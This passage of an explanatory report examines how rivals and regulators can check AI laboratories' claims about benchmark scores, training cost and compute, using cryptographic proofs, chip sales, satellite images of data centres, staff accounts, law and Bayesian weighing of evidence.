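| Sable | A complete answer | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a text | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | Loss on an auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
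| VeriLoRA | One step of limited fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds |

The times were measured on different chips and at different security levels, so they can be compared only roughly. Liang and colleagues' figure is also less reliable than the others because they timed the main parts of the calculation separately on artificial numbers and added the times together, instead of proving the loss of a real trained model.

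FlashProve is already fast enough for some benchmarks. In a multiple-choice test, the verifier needs to check only one token, the letter of the answer. At FlashProve's speed, a laboratory could prove its model's answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours on one chip. The proof would take much longer for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. In an agentic test, the laboratory would also have to prove what the model's tools and test environment did.

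The proofs apply to a slightly altered version of the model. Proof systems need whole numbers, but AI chips normally use decimals and round them as they go, so developers first convert the model. FlashProve's converted model produces a different next token from the original in 7–9% of cases, and Sable's does in about 14%. But on two standard benchmarks, Sable's versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals.

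Sable adds less time relative to running the model normally, taking 41 to 50 times as long, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a laboratory using it would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models that are already open.

Some researchers reduce computing time by proving only part of a model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of a random selection of a model's layers, including one run on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Like random checks of training segments, these proofs can miss a falsehood confined to one part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's intermediate values and reveals a small sample of them. The commitment takes about six milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM took 388 seconds,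 but the guarantee depends on the assumption that different models produce recognisably different values.

Secure hardware is another alternative. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a laboratory and an auditor load the model and the benchmark into a protected part of a processor, which runs the benchmark and signs the result. The paper presents a working prototype with Llama 3.1. Readers have to trust the maker of the processor, which could be a problem between the United States and China.

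### Proving how a laboratory trained a model

Training is much harder to prove than testing, because the proof has to cover every update to the parameters. A laboratory would need more than two years to prove a run of 78,000 steps at the speed Kaizen achieved on a model with only 10 million parameters.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove, since a developer can leave most of the model unchanged and train a small addition. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves single fine-tuning steps, but each proof takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to combine the steps into one proof that a model came from a public starting model by a declared procedure on committed data. Such a proof could have helped in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, but only if Huawei had prepared for it during training.

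Nobody can yet produce a zero-knowledge proof of a leading model's pre-training. An earlier estimate put the cost at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they think would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). The laboratory would commit to its data, starting parameters and model design beforehand, then publish hashes of its intermediate results as it trained. An auditor would pick training steps at random, and the laboratory would rerun them and prove in zero knowledge that selected parts of the results matched the hashes.

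Hashes alone would not be enough, because a laboratory could publish a consistent set for a training run that never took place. The design therefore includes a device, ideally owned by the auditor, that records the traffic between the laboratory's computers, and the proof has to match this traffic as well as the hashes.

Most of this exists only as a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made the training of a 7-billion-parameter model exactly repeatable on eight H100 chips, which slowed the run by 1.6–8.2%. Their other overhead figures are largely estimates, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the design as it stands could not have settled the argument over what it cost to train.

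### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the model that the laboratory chose to commit to. Like a test of a released model, it gives a lower bound on the laboratory's capabilities, but it cannot show that the laboratory has no better model.

A proof of one training run likewise cannot show that no other run took place. To rule out other runs, a verifier would have to account for all the laboratory's computing, including undeclared machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals to do this with logs from the chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a computing cluster. Both kinds of record cover only the chips and clusters the verifier knows about.

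Misleading reports of failure are the hardest to detect with these proofs. A laboratory can discredit a promising method by deliberately choosing poor settings, and a proof would show only that it ran the experiment as described. A competitor could ask to choose some of the settings after the laboratory has committed to its code, but the laboratory could have sabotaged the code too.

### When declining to give a proof is a bad sign

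A laboratory that has made up a score will decline to prove it, because the proof would fail unless the proof system had a fault. Such faults are possible. According to Solberg, a computer has checked the mathematics behind FlashProve, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement it.

Laboratories can easily decline to provide such proofs at present because honest ones decline too. The tools are new, proofs cost money, and a company may worry about leaking its methods. Even Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on a Meta model instead of one of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve's developers call it "intermediate progress".

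Suppose that 100 laboratories each claim a high score, and 20 of the claims are false. If only 5% of the honest laboratories offer a proof, 96 laboratories offer none, and 20 of these, or 21%, are lying, so a competitor learns almost nothing from a refusal. If proofs become easy and routine, and 90% of the honest laboratories offer one, only 28 laboratories offer none, and 71% of these are lying.

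A refusal is also more informative when it costs the laboratory money. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme by Kang and colleagues in which a company commits to its model, a customer commits to a secret test, and both pay a deposit. The customer then reveals the test, and the company loses its deposit if it refuses or fails to prove the accuracy it claimed. An honest company would have considered the cost and the risk of leaks before paying the deposit, so it has little reason to back out afterwards.

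These proofs don't help against a laboratory that is hiding a lead, since it can truthfully prove that an older model does badly. Competitors who treat a willingness to give proofs as a sign of honesty would trust that laboratory too much.

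## Checking claims against chips, electricity, staff and other outside evidence

A laboratory decides what to put in its papers and which model to commit to in a proof, but it has much less control over its suppliers' sales records, the cooling equipment on its roofs, or what former employees tell journalists. Competitors can check its claims against such evidence, much as the British checked German physics journals against deliveries of heavy water. Most of this evidence concerns how much computing a laboratory has, so it is better for testing claims about cost and scale than claims about methods.

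### Chip purchases and smuggling

A laboratory's chips set a ceiling on its training compute:

training compute ≤ number of chips × operations per second per chip × training time

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can trace most sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could also trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

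OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so knowing who owns the chips often doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each laboratory's use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. These estimates would expose a claim by OpenAI to have had 4 million, but the ranges overlap too much to show which of the two laboratories had more. They also reveal little about any single training run, since about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers.

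Estimates for China are less certain because smugglers bring in many chips that American export controls forbid. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

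Some of the evidence on smuggling is easy to fake. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Inspections can fail too. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers installed chips in data centres abroad, dismantled them after they passed inspection, and shipped them to China for DeepSeek.

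Customs records are harder to falsify when two countries keep them separately. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries sometimes classify the same goods differently, but smuggling would also explain the gap.

A supplier's files can be more specific. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes records of the technical help Nvidia gave DeepSeek. The chairman of the House committee on China used them to criticise Nvidia, but they also support DeepSeek's statement that it used H800 chips. They don't rule out that it used other chips too.

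### Data centres seen from above

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power it uses. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans, and calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Analysts can use a data centre's cooling capacity to estimate how much electricity its computing equipment uses, after allowing for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, one group of analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit document. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so an estimate of 100 MW means roughly 70 to 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a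 much larger error. The same group once got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

A series of images can also show when a site starts working. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the signs were coloured streaks left by moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly 150 times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A claim that Huawei had trained a model there with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would be false, because the chips could do only 1.2 × 10²⁷ even at full speed.

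Images don't show which chips are inside a data center. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. If Horinger used only Nvidia's more efficient GB200s, the same power could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

A state could also fake activity by running fans on an empty building. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre without its computers costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, so a working shell the size of Horinger would cost about $2 billion. A decoy with fake equipment would be cheaper, but thermal images might show that it gave off too little heat.

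Satellite images are most useful for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with public statements about a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found enough inconsistencies to conclude that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone.

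### Computing that nobody has declared

A laboratory or state that wants to look weak may hide some of its computing. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a hidden site could be before outsiders would notice it:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an aerial image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
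| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. This limit comes from one small test, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to hide. Electricity records help only partly, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw nearly constant power as data centres do, and a government could generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors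 on some aircraft carriers.

Power data could not have settled the argument about DeepSeek-V3. If H800 servers use as much power as H100 servers, its 2,048 chips needed about 3 MW. Twice as many chips would have needed about 6 MW, which is still too small for satellite searches to find reliably. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to hide, because finishing it in 90 days at 40% of theoretical speed would take about 160,000 H100s and 210 MW.

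Inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss hidden ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international nuclear safeguards had this weakness, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In every case, however, somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before the state had a bomb. Chip sales may likewise reveal a secret AI project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

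Published totals will be too low until somebody traces those purchases. The US Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese AI computing include only verified systems and are lower bounds.

### Hiring, publishing habits and products

Hiring can show what a laboratory is working on, but not how well the work is going. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which borrows ideas from the fight against money laundering, suggests watching job boards along with building permits, customs data and electricity use. It costs a laboratory almost nothing to advertise jobs it doesn't intend to fill, so the people it actually hires are better evidence than its vacancies. Analysts will miss a project that recruits privately or takes its staff from other teams.

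A change in who publishes on a subject can reveal secret work, as Flerov found, but short silences are common. A group that publishes 12 papers a year at random times will publish nothing in about 5% of three-month periods, so an analyst following 100 such groups should expect about five to be silent in any quarter. A new embargo policy would cause a longer silence without any secret breakthrough. A silence is more suspicious when several specialists in one subject stop publishing together and none of them changes jobs. The laboratory could cover the gap by releasing old papers slowly, but comparisons with outdated models might reveal the papers' age.

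Prices can support or undermine claims about cost. If a laboratory says it has made its model ten times cheaper to run, competitors can watch whether it cuts the price and keeps it low as demand grows. Suppose the model really costs $1 per million tokens to run, and the laboratory charges 10 cents to make the claim look true. At a trillion tokens a day, it would lose $900,000 a day, or about $330 million a year. A rich company or a state could afford that for a while. A company may also set a low price to win customers.

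A laboratory that wants to look weak can sell a model that is slower or less capable than its best. Competitors might then notice only that the laboratory's engineers were getting more done than the public model would allow.

### What staff can reveal

Staff can reveal what images and sales records don't, such as which results a paper left out and whether its authors knew about the omission. Their accounts can be precise about their own team but badly wrong about the rest of the company. Some staff have grievances, and a rival or the laboratory itself could send a false informant.

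Anonymous accounts are especially hard to assess. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, the Blackwell, which American rules bar from China. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official would not say how the government knew, and said it expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of the chip's use. If DeepSeek did remove them, their absence would be little evidence against the accusation. Outsiders would need separate evidence, such as shipping records or a named witness.

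### What the law lets officials see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the people who might expose a false claim. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A catastrophe is roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 would usually not protect an engineer who reported an invented benchmark score.

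SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer might therefore break the law by concealing in a paper that a model can help build biological weapons, but not by lying about training costs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but publishing a false paper doesn't count as one. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about a model that rivals don't know exists, but the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

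Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can fine a company for misleading answers. Providers must also keep records of training compute and energy use, with some exceptions for open-source models. Officials could compare these records with a published paper, so the Commission's powers are the most likely of any existing ones to expose a false claim about training.

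However, the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so a competitor might never learn what it found. The Commission's power over models used only for a company's own research is also uncertain. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing.

No American law yet puts government evaluators inside laboratories. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would do so, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such evaluators could check claims about unreleased models if they could see training records as well as the models the company chose to show them. Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators is voluntary.

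A secret government project would need different arrangements. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a special inspector general with technical expertise and a channel for staff to dissent anonymously. These would help a government learn the truth about its own project, but they would not inform its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the United States has lost one source of information. A 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

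### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule allows an analyst to combine several checks by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose a laboratory claims to have trained a highly capable model with a certain amount of computing, and a competitor gives the claim even odds. The paper's numbers are consistent (likelihood ratio 1.5), an independent test of the model matches the reported scores (4), and the laboratory's power use fits the reported computing (3). The odds are then:

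1 × 1.5 × 4 × 3 = 18

Odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95%. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning a false claim that passes one check is no more likely to pass the others. If the power figure came from the laboratory's own press release, a lying laboratory would have made it match the claim, so the ratio for that check should be close to 1. The odds would then be 6 to 1, or about 86%.

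Soviet intelligence exploited this weakness in the 1920s. Epstein recounts that it set up a fake anti-Communist resistance group called the Trust. The group gave pieces of secret information to exiles, who sold them to nine Western intelligence services. The pieces confirmed one another because the same people had prepared them all.

Estimates of computing power can share a source even when nobody intends to deceive. Epoch AI, the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have all estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China, and their ranges overlap. But ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based part of its method on CNAS's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three had worked independently.

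An analyst who knows the expected answer can also steer an estimate toward it unintentionally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that one of its analysts counted chips and estimated that China had the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. The next day, a colleague estimated how much computing Chinese companies needed and got 2.8 million. The colleague knew the first figure and admitted that the second involved much more guesswork, so the match adds little support for the first estimate.

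The best remedy is evidence with a different origin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts its estimate of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 with a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI might have wanted its competitor to look smaller, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. Reported spending suggests a lower figure, since Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo gave it about 75% as much power. But Epoch AI also estimates, independently of the memo, that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents. The final estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

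### Comparing rival explanations

The 95% figure assumes that all false claims are equally likely to pass the checks, but a deliberate deception is much more likely to pass several checks than a mistake is. The table starts with 1,000 hypothetical claims: 500 true, 450 mistaken or exaggerated, and 50 deliberately deceptive. Each row shows how many claims have passed every check so far.

| Checks passed | True | Mistaken | Deceptive | Share that are true |
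|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50% |
| Paper's numbers are consistent | 375 | 203 | 48 | 60% |
| Model test also matches | 300 | 30 | 31 | 83% |
| Power data also match | 270 | 8 | 23 | 90% |

Each of the three checks has the same likelihood ratio on its own as before, but a claim that passes all three has a 90% chance of being true rather than 95%. Because deceivers prepared for the checks, deception accounts for about three-quarters of the false claims that pass, even though it was the rarer kind of falsehood at the start.

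Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described a way of handling such cases in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, including deception, and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits them all equally well does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then looks for evidence that could eliminate an explanation, instead of more support for a favourite.

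In the example, the competitor should look for evidence that a deceiver would struggle to arrange, such as the chip maker's sales records. If those records matched 80% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, a claim that also passed this check would have a 97% chance of being true. Another check of the paper's numbers would hardly help, because nearly all the deceivers would pass it.

More evidence can also produce more disagreement. Smith writes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that American agencies agreed about Soviet missiles in a 1959 estimate, but by 1964 they were arguing about the missiles' capabilities and the number of sites, mainly because they had more data to interpret. Analysts who all agree about a secretive laboratory may know very little about it. They may also be filling the gaps with what they know about somebody else, as American analysts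 did in 1949 when they used German designs as the basis for a report on Soviet air-to-air missiles.

### The opposite mistake

An analyst who looks for deception everywhere will reject true reports. Epstein may have done so when he dismissed Polyakov, the agent code-named Tophat, as Soviet-controlled. He noted that Tophat's reports had been consistent with those of another agent, Fedora, for ten years, but reports from two honest agents describing the same country would also be consistent. The Soviet Union executed Polyakov in 1988, which suggests that he had not been deceiving the Americans on its behalf.

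Theories of deception are hard to disprove because they can explain almost anything. An analyst who suspects deception can attribute agreement between two sources to coordination, and disagreement to a mistake in carrying out the deception. This gives both outcomes a likelihood ratio of 1, so he can't learn from either. Before looking at the evidence, he should write down what he would expect to see if the report were honest, and lower his estimate of deception if he sees it.

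Rejecting every claim in the last row of the table would avoid 31 false claims but also mean ignoring 270 true ones. That makes sense only if believing a false claim does about nine times as much harm as ignoring a true one. A laboratory that could test a rival's method for $200,000 would usually lose more by ignoring a method that works than by testing one that doesn't. A government might consider dropping export controls because a foreign laboratory says it no longer needs advanced chips, but it could reasonably insist on seeing the sales records first.
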